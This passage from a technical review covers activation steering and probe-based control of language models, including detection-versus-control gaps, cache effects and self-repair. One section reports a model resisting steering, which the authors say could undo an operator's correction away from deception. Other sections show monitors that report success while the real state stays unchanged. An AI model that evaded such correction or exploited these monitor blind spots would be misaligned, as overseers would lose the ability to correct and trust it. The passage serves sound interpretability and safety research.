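They call σ(Jv) the push's capacity. It measures how much the push changes the scores relative to one another, and it is close to zero for a by-product that later layers don't use. They call σ(r) responsiveness, which depends on the context and is low when the concept's words are very unlikely or almost certain. For example, raising the scores of these words by 0.1 adds about 0.016 to a probability of 0.2, but about 0.001 to a probability of 0.01. The correlation measures alignment, which is whether the push raises the scores of the right words relative to other words, and if it is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

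In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect. The output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Probe directions had 38% more capacity than random directions, and mean differences had 90% more.

The most effective direction also changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for promoting the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. Position mattered too. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", adding a "green" direction at the word "green" had about three times as large an estimated effect on the final answer as adding it at the last word. A fixed vector can therefore work well at one position but poorly a few words later.

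Shafran and Geva used these results to train "causal probes", which they restricted to the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. Detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering along the probes improved by 17% (Llama) to 118% (Gemma). The restriction removes parts of a probe that are useless for steering, but the restricted probes often steered only about as well as the plain mean difference.

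### Perfect detection of invented names

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model questions about things that do not exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things, even when tested on questions it had not been trained on.

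Steering along the mean difference between the two sets of questions made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. The noise correction can't explain this, because the mean difference doesn't use one. A likelier explanation is that the labels describe the questions, not the replies. The hidden states differ in whatever distinguishes an unfamiliar name from a familiar one, and that difference doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal. Near the end of the network, the model assigned a probability of about 99% to repeating "Nor", the start of the name. Removing the component that detected invented names left this prediction essentially unchanged.

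The researchers also built directions from the model's output matrix, which contains a vector for each possible next word. Their second detector favours cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". The refusal direction favours words such as "No" and "cannot" over words such as "Yes" and "The". The refusal direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the second detector, an angle of about 83 degrees, and a cosine of −0.06 with the mean difference. Two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative.

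Across four models, the cosine between the two word-based directions was between 0.12 and 0.20, and Galeone and colleagues treat this small, stable value as a signature of the gap between detection and control. A simpler explanation is that the word lists overlap. Both directions give "I" a positive weight and "The" a negative one, while "It" has a positive weight in the detector and a negative weight in the refusal direction. If the vectors for different words were unrelated and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The same lists would produce a similar value in other models, so the agreement between models is weak evidence of a shared property.

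To bridge the gap, the researchers rotated the word-based detector 15 degrees towards the refusal direction:

d = cos 15° · d_det + sin 15° · d_ref⊥ ≈ 0.97 d_det + 0.26 d_ref⊥

Here d_ref⊥ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detector, scaled to length 1. On new questions, adding d raised refusals from 40% to 73% for 30 obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for 30 subtler inventions, such as "the Treaty of Valmora". It caused one false refusal in 55 questions about real things.

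The rotation may have contributed little to the improvement. In a preliminary test on 20 invented names, the model refused 60% of the questions without steering, 85% with the unrotated detector and 90% with the 15-degree rotation. The last two figures differ by a single question, and every angle up to 90 degrees gave a refusal rate between 80% and 90%. On the new questions, the researchers compared the rotated direction only with no steering. The word-based detector could already partly change the model's behavior, and had reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40% in another test.

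Galeone and colleagues also tried to close the loop by using the detector's signal from one layer's MLP output to adjust attention in later layers, but none of their nine versions changed the results. They attribute this to the weak signal from a single layer, where invented and real names differed by only about 0.01, compared with about 50 in the residual stream. But a gate can rescale its input, so the difference matters only relative to the noise. Attention in the later layers may also have had too little influence on refusals, because removing it entirely from layer 17 onwards raised them only from 60% to 75%.

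### Why the angle does not predict steerability

Galeone and colleagues concluded that a small angle between a detector and a known lever does not mean that the behaviour is easy to steer. They compared invented names with a behaviour that is easy to steer. When asked for data in the JSON format, the Gemma model always wrapped it in the marks that set off a block of code. The researchers subtracted the output vector for the code mark from the one for an opening brace. The resulting direction distinguished wrapped from unwrapped replies, and adding it removed the marks from every reply. None of 100 random directions did so.

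The angle here is zero only because the same vector is used for both detection and steering. The mean difference between wrapped and unwrapped replies was nearly perpendicular to this vector, just as the mean difference for invented names was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. The angle measured this way was therefore about the same for the behaviour that was easy to steer and the one that was not.

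The angle also depends on which detector and which lever one chooses. The two detectors of invented names both worked almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) steered models towards simple topics such as yoga and coffee, and found that successful directions from different methods could be nearly perpendicular. A detected property can still affect a model's behaviour when the angle between detector and lever is large. In a small Llama model, the cosine between them was 0.20, and the model refused every question about invented names without any steering.

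Galeone and colleagues argue that a behaviour is steerable when the direction that controls it also detects it. As a detector, the direction for code marks had an AUROC of about 1, compared with about 0.7 for the refusal direction. Measuring this requires a direction that already steers, so it can't replace a steering test. Two behaviours are also too few to establish a rule.

Wide separation between positive and negative examples doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the degree of separation and how well steering worked.

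### Comparing directions at equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the best detector and the mean difference. They used models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Each direction has the form

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

scaled to length 1, where I is the identity matrix. Adding λ to every variance weakens the correction for noise, and for very large λ the direction becomes δ. It also makes the matrix invertible when there are fewer examples than dimensions. In the two-entry example, the average variance is 2.125. With λ at that value, the direction is about 19 degrees from δ instead of 62, and with λ ten times as large it is about 2 degrees away.

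A direction can seem better at changing a property only because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker steered the model on 200 neutral sentences and measured how much its next-word predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. They then compared the directions at strengths that produced the same small divergence. This is fairer than comparing them at equal strength, but directions with equal side effects on neutral text may still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

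They measured steering on truthfulness by how much it favoured a true answer over the most likely false one, and steering on sentiment by how much it favoured positive words over negative ones. The best probes had λ between one and three times the average variance and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance. For truthfulness, the direction with λ equal to the average variance had only 21% to 64% of δ's steering effect.

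The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. For each of the 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, they found the range of directions that performed within one standard error of the best at probing, and the corresponding range for steering. In 59 combinations, the steering range lay further towards δ, although the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was an early Llama layer where δ did not improve truthfulness. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the choice of a single layer, but the 60 combinations are not independent because they share three models and two datasets.

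Most of the pattern follows from the noise correction. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's effect by assuming that only the part of the push along δ matters. For example, if a direction has a cosine of 0.3 to δ and the limit on side effects allows a push 1.4 times as hard, its predicted effect is 0.3 × 1.4 = 42% of δ's. The predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00.

The best steering direction for sentiment was less stable. In the main test, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than δ, and the best probe steered about as well as δ. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while steering used the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". When both used the shorter text, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The advantage also varied with depth. The best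 probe and the best steering direction still differed in all three models, so the evidence for that difference is much stronger than the evidence for any particular method of finding the best steering direction.

### When one direction does both jobs

Some directions work well for both detecting a property and changing it. Galeone and colleagues cite the best-known example, the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts, which detects harmful requests and controls refusal. The reward-hacking direction that Meek and colleagues used for their cap predicted cheating, and the cap reduced it.

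In a third example, Sadeghi and Becker asked factual questions and allowed the answer "I don't know". They trained a probe to predict whether any of six attempts at a question would be correct. On uncertain errors, steering along the probe's direction added 73% to 100% as many abstentions as steering along δ did.

The labels may explain much of this success. Meek and colleagues compared cheating with declining to cheat, both things the model does. In the factual test, the models abstained on most questions that had no correct attempt, so the labels largely separated abstaining from answering correctly. In the test with invented names, the labels described only the questions. But labelling behaviour isn't enough. Basu and colleagues built their steering vector by comparing caught hazards with missed ones, and it still left most errors uncorrected.

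A direction may also detect a property without affecting the model's output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering worked when a concept's direction lined up with the directions the model uses to score words, but had no effect when the concept was present in the hidden state without this alignment.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering was more successful when the differences within pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. If half the pairs differ by (1, 1) and half by (1, −1), the average difference is (1, 0), which matches none of the pairs.

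The context can matter as much as the direction. In the factual test, steering towards "unknown" increased abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors where the model's answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept giving the same wrong answer. This fits with responsiveness, because steering has more effect when the alternative is already fairly likely.

Steering can also work where a readout fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that make a model perform a task even though the model's own output matrix can't decode the task's answer from the hidden state. A small nonlinear probe found the missing information in five of ten such cases. A weak readout is therefore no reason to rule out using a direction to steer the model.

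### Fitting the two directions separately

A safer design uses a detector w, fitted to separate the classes, and a lever v, chosen for its effect on behaviour. CAST already separates the two, and a cap can do so as well. To lower the readout from w·h to a limit τ, it would make the edit

h ← h − ((w·h − τ) / (w·v)) v

In the two-entry example, w = (0.5, 2), v = δ = (2, 0.5) and w·v = 2. Lowering the readout by 1 therefore requires subtracting half of δ, or (1, 0.25).

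This cap is unsafe when the two directions are nearly perpendicular, because its denominator is then close to zero and it allows very large edits. If both directions have length 1 and their cosine is 0.12, lowering the readout by 1 takes an edit of length 8.3. In such cases, the detector should determine only whether to intervene, and behavioural tests should determine how strongly.

Sadeghi and Becker tried the gated design on their factual questions, steering along δ only when the probe flagged a question. They compared it with a gate based on the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. Each cell below gives the increase in abstention, in percentage points, first on uncertain errors and then on questions the model had answered correctly.

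| Model | Steer every question | Probe gate | Word-uncertainty gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44.4 / 7.5 | 28.9 / 2.5 | 40.0 / 3.4 |
| Qwen | 30.1 / 3.0 | 25.2 / 0.8 | 22.8 / 1.3 |
| Gemma | 18.3 / 0.8 | 17.4 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 0.6 |

Steering every question more weakly can also protect correct answers. For the same loss of correct answers as the probe gate, this gained 24.9 points in Llama, 12.2 in Qwen and 15.0 in Gemma, less than the gate in all three models. The separate detector therefore helped, most clearly in Qwen, but the word-uncertainty gate was about as good overall and works without access to hidden states.

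A direction used to detect a property should be tested on held-out examples from the situations where the loop will run, with checks for shortcuts such as the source of a text. A direction used to change the property should be tested by comparing its effect on behaviour with that of a random direction that has the same side effects, since almost any edit will change some answers the model was uncertain about. Checking that an edit reaches later layers isn't enough. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies robot-control models, rejects a definition of controllability because a feature can pass through the network without changing what the model does.

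If no direction passes the steering test, the detector can still be useful. Basu and colleagues suggest running their probe as a separate monitor that flags likely errors for a person to review.

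## How the rest of the network responds to a correction

The layers after a steering edit process it as ordinary input. They can amplify it, change its direction or cancel part of it, and attention carries some of the result to later tokens. A loop that doesn't account for these effects can overcorrect, or keep correcting after the problem has gone.

### From one layer to the next

To see how steering affects later layers, researchers run the same text with and without it and compare the hidden states at each layer. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), which steers a single model into several roles, the angle between the two states was about 12 degrees at the steered layer and more than 40 degrees at the last layer.

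*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found the reverse in a diffusion language model. Steering at layer 6 changed a probe's estimate of how far the model had progressed in refining its text, but by the final blocks the estimate had almost returned to its unsteered value. Only extreme targets left a lasting difference. The edit might still have survived in directions the probe doesn't measure, so this result doesn't prove that the network erased it.

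In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors to improve a model's mathematics, one layer at a time, and tracked the change each vector caused in later layers. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the change one layer later pointed in much the same direction for every token, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to the average change. The cosine then fell, though never below 0.3, and rose again near the output. The change was nearly perpendicular to the steering vectors trained for those later layers, so a controller that used one of those vectors as its readout would barely detect it.

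*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* proposes a measure of how strongly the network amplifies an edit. It adds ten random vectors to a layer's hidden state, each 1% as long as the state, and divides the average change in the output scores by the vectors' length. A high value means that steering at that layer will have unpredictable effects. Shafran and Geva found that the output responds to only about 1% of possible directions, and a steering vector may lie much closer to those than a random vector does, so the measure probably understates how strongly the network amplifies steering vectors.

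### What stays in the cache

At each layer, attention compares the current token with the stored keys of earlier tokens and uses the resulting weights to average their stored values. A correction applied at token 40 changes the keys and values stored for that token in later layers. The software doesn't recompute them, so they can still affect token 400, long after the controller has switched off.

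The values seem to matter much more than the keys. In a test of refusal steering, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) replaced the steered run's attention weights at each token with those from an unsteered run, which made little difference. Removing steering's effect on the values changed the average attack success rate by at least 45%. Later tokens therefore attend to much the same positions as before but collect different content from them.

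In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) showed that one edit to the cache can affect a whole reply. They changed the keys and values at the end of the prompt once, to make small models reason step by step. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on science questions rose from 74.3% to 79.3%, while ordinary steering at every token left it at 74.2%. On school maths problems, the cache edit lowered accuracy slightly, from 68.5% to 67.2%. Belitsky and colleagues argue, from intuition rather than measurement, that the effects of steering every token compound across layers and tokens until the model is oversteered, whereas the effects of a single edit to finished cache entries do not.

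A simple model shows how such accumulation could work. Suppose a controller adds a push of 1 at every token after a prompt of 100 unsteered tokens, and each token also changes by half of the average change at all earlier positions. The first steered token changes by 1, the hundredth by about 1.29 and the three-hundredth by 1.5. If the controller then switches off, the next token still changes by 0.5. This effect takes another 1,200 tokens to halve, because it fades only as later, less affected tokens lower the average. Real attention gives some positions more weight than others, so the true figures could be very different.

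In this example, a controller tuned on the first few tokens is 50% stronger than intended by the end of the reply. A controller that keeps measuring can reduce its push, but a probe below the steered layer detects the build-up late, since it reaches the probe only through the generated words. This delay increases the risk of overshoot.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, measured how far the effect of a single intervention carries through later layers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Morise fed prepared texts to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, added a steering vector once at layer 16, and compared the active features with those typical of the target kind of text. The effect was still visible at layers 20, 24,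 28 and 31, and the steering strength that best matched the target was similar at each.

The pulse seemed to have little effect at the next token, and Morise concludes that steering has to be repeated to last. But Morise measured this at layer 16. If the pulse was added to that layer's output, as the description suggests, it could have reached the next token's layer-16 state only by changing the word in between. Feeding in the word the steered model chose also made little difference. The experiment therefore shows that one changed word matters little, but it doesn't show how much of the pulse's effect the cache carries forward.

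### Right answers from unnatural states

An edit can give the network a new value to compute with, or it can just bias the computation towards a certain answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, devised a test to distinguish these effects. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two puzzles in which it follows a sequence of moves and writes the state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves.

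The researchers edited the hidden state at the token for this bit so that it encoded the opposite value, and left the written token unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases in one puzzle and 91% in the other. Edits of the same kind in unrelated directions did so in about 2% of cases. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had supplied a state that the model applied the move to, rather than a fixed answer.

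They then tested function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. In the first puzzle, a function vector produced the wanted next state in 64% of new cases. But at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace where the earlier edit had changed the bit, so it reached similar results mostly through changes outside that subspace.

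The comparison with the network's natural states used two language tasks: putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating from English to Spanish with a Llama model. The correct prompt demonstrates the task with ten worked examples. The shuffled prompt mixes up the answers among those examples, so it no longer demonstrates the task correctly. The natural change is the difference between the hidden states that the two prompts produce at the last token. The table shows how much each intervention on the shuffled prompt raised the model's preference for the right answer, as a share of the gain from copying in the correct prompt's hidden states at the chosen layer and all later ones.

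| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering therefore led to the right answer without recreating the internal state that normally produces it.

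A vector 77 times as long as the natural change between the correct and shuffled prompts is not necessarily 77 times outside the natural range. That change is small because the prompts contain the same words in a different arrangement, and two unrelated prompts would differ by much more. Shih and colleagues had also chosen tasks and strengths at which steering worked well. The transplant may have failed because the later layers could still use information from the shuffled examples at earlier positions, which overrode the single natural state. The needed information may also be spread over several layers.

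Two further tests support the view that steering biases the answer. When the researchers added the steering vector and subtracted it a few layers later, its task-specific effect disappeared, so the network had not converted the vector into a lasting state of its own. When they kept the task but changed which labels stood for the answers, the unsteered models switched to the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse.

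A loop that checks only the output would count the full-strength vectors as successes. Checking only the output may be enough for a one-word answer. In a longer computation, though, later steps have to use the corrected value, and a right answer at one step doesn't guarantee that they will.

### How capability decays outside the natural range

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer an account of why strong pushes do damage. During training, a layer's hidden states concentrate in a limited region, and the later layers learn to process states from that region. Steering moves a state along a straight line that eventually leaves it, after which the later layers become less reliable. Xu and colleagues describe this loss with a validity factor, which depends on the steering strength m:

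D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Validity is 1 at m₀, and L and p set how quickly it falls on either side. They then distinguish preference, the model's leaning towards the target attribute, from utility, its ability to produce a sensible answer at all. On a log-odds scale,

preference = (αm + β) · D(m) + b

utility = β′ · D(m) + b′

The push raises preference directly through the term αm, but it affects utility only by reducing validity. For example, let α = 1, L = 100 and p = 1, with the other constants in the preference formula set to zero. At strengths of 5, 10 and 20, validity is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and preference is 4, 5 and 4. Preference falls as the strength increases beyond 10, even though the push is meant to raise it.

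This reversal is dangerous in a loop. A controller that measures behaviour will respond to a shortfall by pushing harder, which makes the shortfall worse. One that measures the projection at the steered layer will not detect the reversal, because the projection keeps rising with the push.

The formulas fitted measurements from a Gemma and a Qwen model closely, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings, and they worked for fine-tuned weights as well as for steering. But the preference formula has nine adjustable constants, since m₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative strengths, and it contains no measured distance from the natural range. The fits, though good evidence for the shape of the curves, therefore only weakly support the explanation. Utility is also a narrow measure, because it is the combined probability of just two prepared answers, one with the attribute and one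 with its opposite. A model that gave most of the probability to a third sensible answer would score badly.

### Predicting the outcome from the first tokens

If the outcome of steering depends on how the push spreads through the network, it should be possible to predict the outcome early from the spread. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.4 million steered replies from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 target concepts and 50 prompts. A language model labelled each reply as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the reply no longer answers the prompt coherently). Averaged over all steering strengths, only 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector.

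The predictor needs only the first six tokens generated with steering. It runs the same tokens through the unsteered model and compares the two sets of hidden states at several layers. Performance was measured by macro-F1, which weights the three outcomes equally and has a maximum of 1. On concepts absent from its training data, the predictor scored about 0.72 for vectors built from mean differences and 0.65 to 0.69 for vectors taken from probe weights. The first two tokens supplied more than three quarters of the useful information, and the direction of the change in the hidden states mattered more than its size.

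The software can choose a steering strength by generating a few tokens at every strength, ranking the strengths by the predictor's estimate of success, and writing full replies only for the best. With up to 20 full replies per case, this method found a working strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

The predictor detected at least 87% of oversteered replies, so it would be useful for flagging oversteering. However, it misclassified 20% to 37% of successful replies as understeered. A controller that raised the steering strength whenever the predictor indicated understeering would therefore sometimes spoil a reply that was going well.

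### Self-repair after a part is removed

Researchers first saw networks compensate for interference when they removed components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that disabling one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to make up for part of the loss. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. When these heads are removed, other components compensate, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of this effect to two heads that normally work against them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair in many later layers of several models, though the amount varied from head to head.

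This looks like a network detecting damage and responding to it, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a simpler explanation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found that one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied it by a dose λ, which is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for none and −1 for the opposite one. The contribution of a later component to the verdict followed a straight line:

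E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own = 1 and γ = −3. The component then contributes −2 in the normal network, opposing the verdict, and +1 once the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases, though someone who saw only these two values might conclude that it had begun to compensate for the missing signal.

Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. The evidence comes mainly from one task, read at one token, although seven of ten heads tested in GPT-2 Small behaved the same way.

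If steering meets such counterweights, they will cancel a fixed share of the push, and a somewhat stronger push will make up for it. They have no target, and their effect doesn't depend on whether the push is helpful. But the linear relationship holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and responses levelled off at larger doses, so it is a poor guide to vectors dozens of times the natural size.

### Endogenous Steering Resistance

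McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupts a steered answer with a statement that it has made a mistake, then returns to the question, even though the steering continues. They call this Endogenous Steering Resistance.

In one experiment, researchers gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, while boosting an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every generated token. A second language model split each reply wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt out of 100. The researchers adjusted each feature's strength until first attempts scored about 30. In one case, a feature for body positions led the Llama model to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. The model then wrote "Wait, I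 made a mistake!" and gave a better answer, raising its score from 0 to 75.

The Llama model restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. Without steering, none of 7,892 replies from the tested models contained a restart. Steering with directions derived from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

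The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each recovered in less than 1% of replies. Size may not be the only reason they recovered less often than the large model. The researchers steered the large model at 41% of its depth, partly because this produced clearer recoveries, and the others at 48% to 62%, which left fewer layers to process the change. They also counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed replies that drifted back to the topic without one.

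To look for an internal cause, McKenzie and colleagues compared the features active in answers paired with the right question and in answers paired with the wrong one, and selected 26. Setting these to zero cut restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies, so most restarts still happened without them. Removing randomly chosen similar features did not reduce recoveries. About half of the 26 were more active on off-topic text and half on on-topic text, and removing either group reduced recoveries by a similar amount, so the features are not simply detectors of off-topic text.

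Telling the large model to stop and get back on track when it went off-topic raised its restart rate to 31.7% and its recovery rate to 14.8%. The instruction had less effect on the smaller models. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on invented examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The training didn't include steering, so the model may have learned the form of a correction without any practice at answering while being steered.

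Off-topic words can prompt the model to restart its answer without any internal warning signal. The unsteered model, given the beginning of an off-topic reply, restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and improved its answer in about 95% of those. Continued steering hinders this correction. With steering on, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of comparable cases and improved its answer in about half of those.

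The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. In 447 recoveries, the text after the restart scored 54.5 on average for relevance. A steered continuation scored 8.7 with no help and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. Part of the rest may be a selection effect, because the 447 cases were selected for having a better second attempt, while the comparison continuations were not selected for success.

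### Protection against tampering, or an obstacle to correction

McKenzie and colleagues point out that this resistance could be good or bad for safety. If an attacker steers a model towards harmful text, the model's tendency to return to its original task offers some protection, and a one-line instruction can strengthen that tendency. But the same tendency might undo an operator's attempt to steer a model away from deception. The researchers argue that the model cannot distinguish between the two kinds of steering.

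Their experiments give only modest support to either reading. Most steered replies contained no recovery, so the protection is weak. The study also left out abstract features, such as one for politely declining a request, because models rarely treat that kind of steering as abnormal. Safety steering usually targets abstract qualities like refusal and honesty, and an attack on them would too. The prefilling result suggests that resistance depends on text that is visibly out of place. Steering that keeps the text fluent and relevant might therefore never trigger a restart, whether it makes the text dishonest or honest.

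### Two processes correcting the same error

When a controller outside the network and a process inside it respond to the same error, each can be well behaved alone and unstable in combination. Let x be the readout, with the controller pulling it towards r₁ with gain k₁ and the internal process towards r₂ with gain k₂:

x ← x + k₁(r₁ − x) + k₂(r₂ − x)

If the controller and the network's internal process have the same target, each step multiplies the error by 1 − k₁ − k₂, where k₁ and k₂ are their gains. If both gains are 1.2, either process alone multiplies the error by −0.2, so it overshoots slightly and then settles. Together they multiply the error by −1.4, so it grows in size by 40% at every step. An engineer who tuned the controller without allowing for the internal process would not expect this.

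If the controller and the network's internal process have different targets, the readout settles between them. With a target of 4 for the controller, 0 for the internal process, and equal gains small enough for stability, it settles at 2. Adding an integral term to the controller would bring the readout to 4, but the controller would have to push against the internal process permanently. If both accumulated their errors, neither would reach its target. With integral gains of 0.1, the readout would stay at 2 while the two pushes grew by 0.2 per step in opposite directions. After 100 steps, each push would have grown by 20. The conflict would not be visible in the steady readout, even though the hidden state had moved far outside its natural range.

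None of these studies shows that language models contain an internal process that accumulates error in this way. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe respond in proportion and have no memory. A restart does leave a kind of memory, because the correction stays in the text and influences what follows. However, McKenzie and colleagues kept their steering fixed and did not test how a controller would react to that memory.

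A controller that averages its readout over recent tokens is the most likely to interfere with a restart. After the model has returned to the question, the average still includes the off-topic passage, so the controller keeps correcting an error that no longer exists. Pausing the controller at each restart would prevent this, but it would also let a model return to the behaviour the controller was meant to stop, because each restart would suspend the correction.

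## What a readout still measures once it is being acted on

Researchers measure a probe's accuracy on unedited hidden states. Once a loop acts on the probe's readings, it changes those states, the replies that follow and the records operators later study. The measured accuracy may then no longer apply, even though the probe is the same.

### How a correction confirms itself

Let s be the true state of some property, such as how toxic a half-written reply is becoming, and let ε be the probe's error. The readout is

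r = s + ε

Suppose a readout r = s + ε measures a state s with error ε, and the wanted value is 0. The obvious correction is to subtract r from the state, which leaves s − (s + ε) = −ε. A second reading with the same error gives −ε + ε = 0, so the readout equals the wanted value on every input, however wrong the first reading was.

Suppose s and ε are independent, with variances of 1 and 0.25. The correction then reduces the standard deviation of the true state from 1 to 0.5, but the readout looks the same as if the correction had removed all the variation. The remaining variation comes entirely from the probe's own error, which the probe cannot detect.

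A linear probe always gives the same score to the same hidden state, so its errors don't vary randomly from one reading to the next. They come mostly from other information in the state, such as a medical topic that raises a toxicity score. If the edit doesn't change that information, the reading after the edit includes the same error as the reading before it.

A more cautious controller subtracts only a fraction k of the reading. The table shows the results for the same variances.

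| Fraction subtracted (k) | Standard deviation of true state | Standard deviation of new reading | Correlation between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |

The true state varies least at k = 0.8, which is the share of the readout's variance that comes from the true state (1/1.25). At that point the new reading is uncorrelated with the true state. If the reading still predicted the state, the controller could use it to reduce the variation further. A controller that makes better use of a readout therefore leaves less information in it for a monitor. At k = 0.9, higher readings go with slightly lower true states.

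A cap preserves more of the information in a readout. Readings within the limit come from states the cap hasn't edited, so they are as informative as before, but every state beyond the limit ends up with the same reading.

### A success rate that follows from the formula

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, train a logistic probe and use its weights, scaled to length 1, as a steering direction. At each steered layer, they calculate the smallest push that brings the probe's probability to 0.9999, or to 0.0001 when they steer away from a concept. If g is the probe's current score, g* the target score and w the weights, the strength of the push is

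α = (g* − g) / ‖w‖

A probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a score of about 9.21. The toy probe with weights (0.5, 1, 0.5) gave the hidden state (2, −1, 3) a score of 0.5. Its weights have a length of about 1.22, so raising the score to 9.21 would take a push of strength about 7.1.

The researchers then applied the same probe to the edited state and counted a success if the probability had reached the target. This "probe-target success rate" was 100% in all eight settings (four datasets, with steering in both directions), even though some pushes had strengths of up to 249, compared with medians of 3.6 to 12.4. A lower rate was hardly possible because the formula solves for the push that brings the probability to the target, and even a probe with random weights would have scored 100%.

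In one example, the researchers steered a model towards hate speech, and it wrote "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." A model can therefore meet the probe's target while writing the opposite, though a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the target doesn't guarantee good output, so they had a language model judge replies to neutral movie-review prompts without knowing which method had produced them. In the 160 of 300 cases where every method's output was valid, the strength of the target sentiment, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with RAPTOR. Another method of finding the direction, used with the same rule for steering strength, reached 2.14. Steering had a real effect, but far smaller than a 100% success rate suggests. The judge also gave the unsteered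 replies 5.61 out of 10 for "overall steering success" and RAPTOR's 6.05, so that score seems to depend mostly on something other than steering.

The study's intervention rate is more informative because it uses readings from before each edit, which could either meet the target or miss it. The state was short of the target in 54% to 83% of the combinations of layer and prompt. The rate still doesn't cleanly describe the unsteered model, because the method works through the layers in order and the later states include the effects of earlier edits.

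### The thermostat problem

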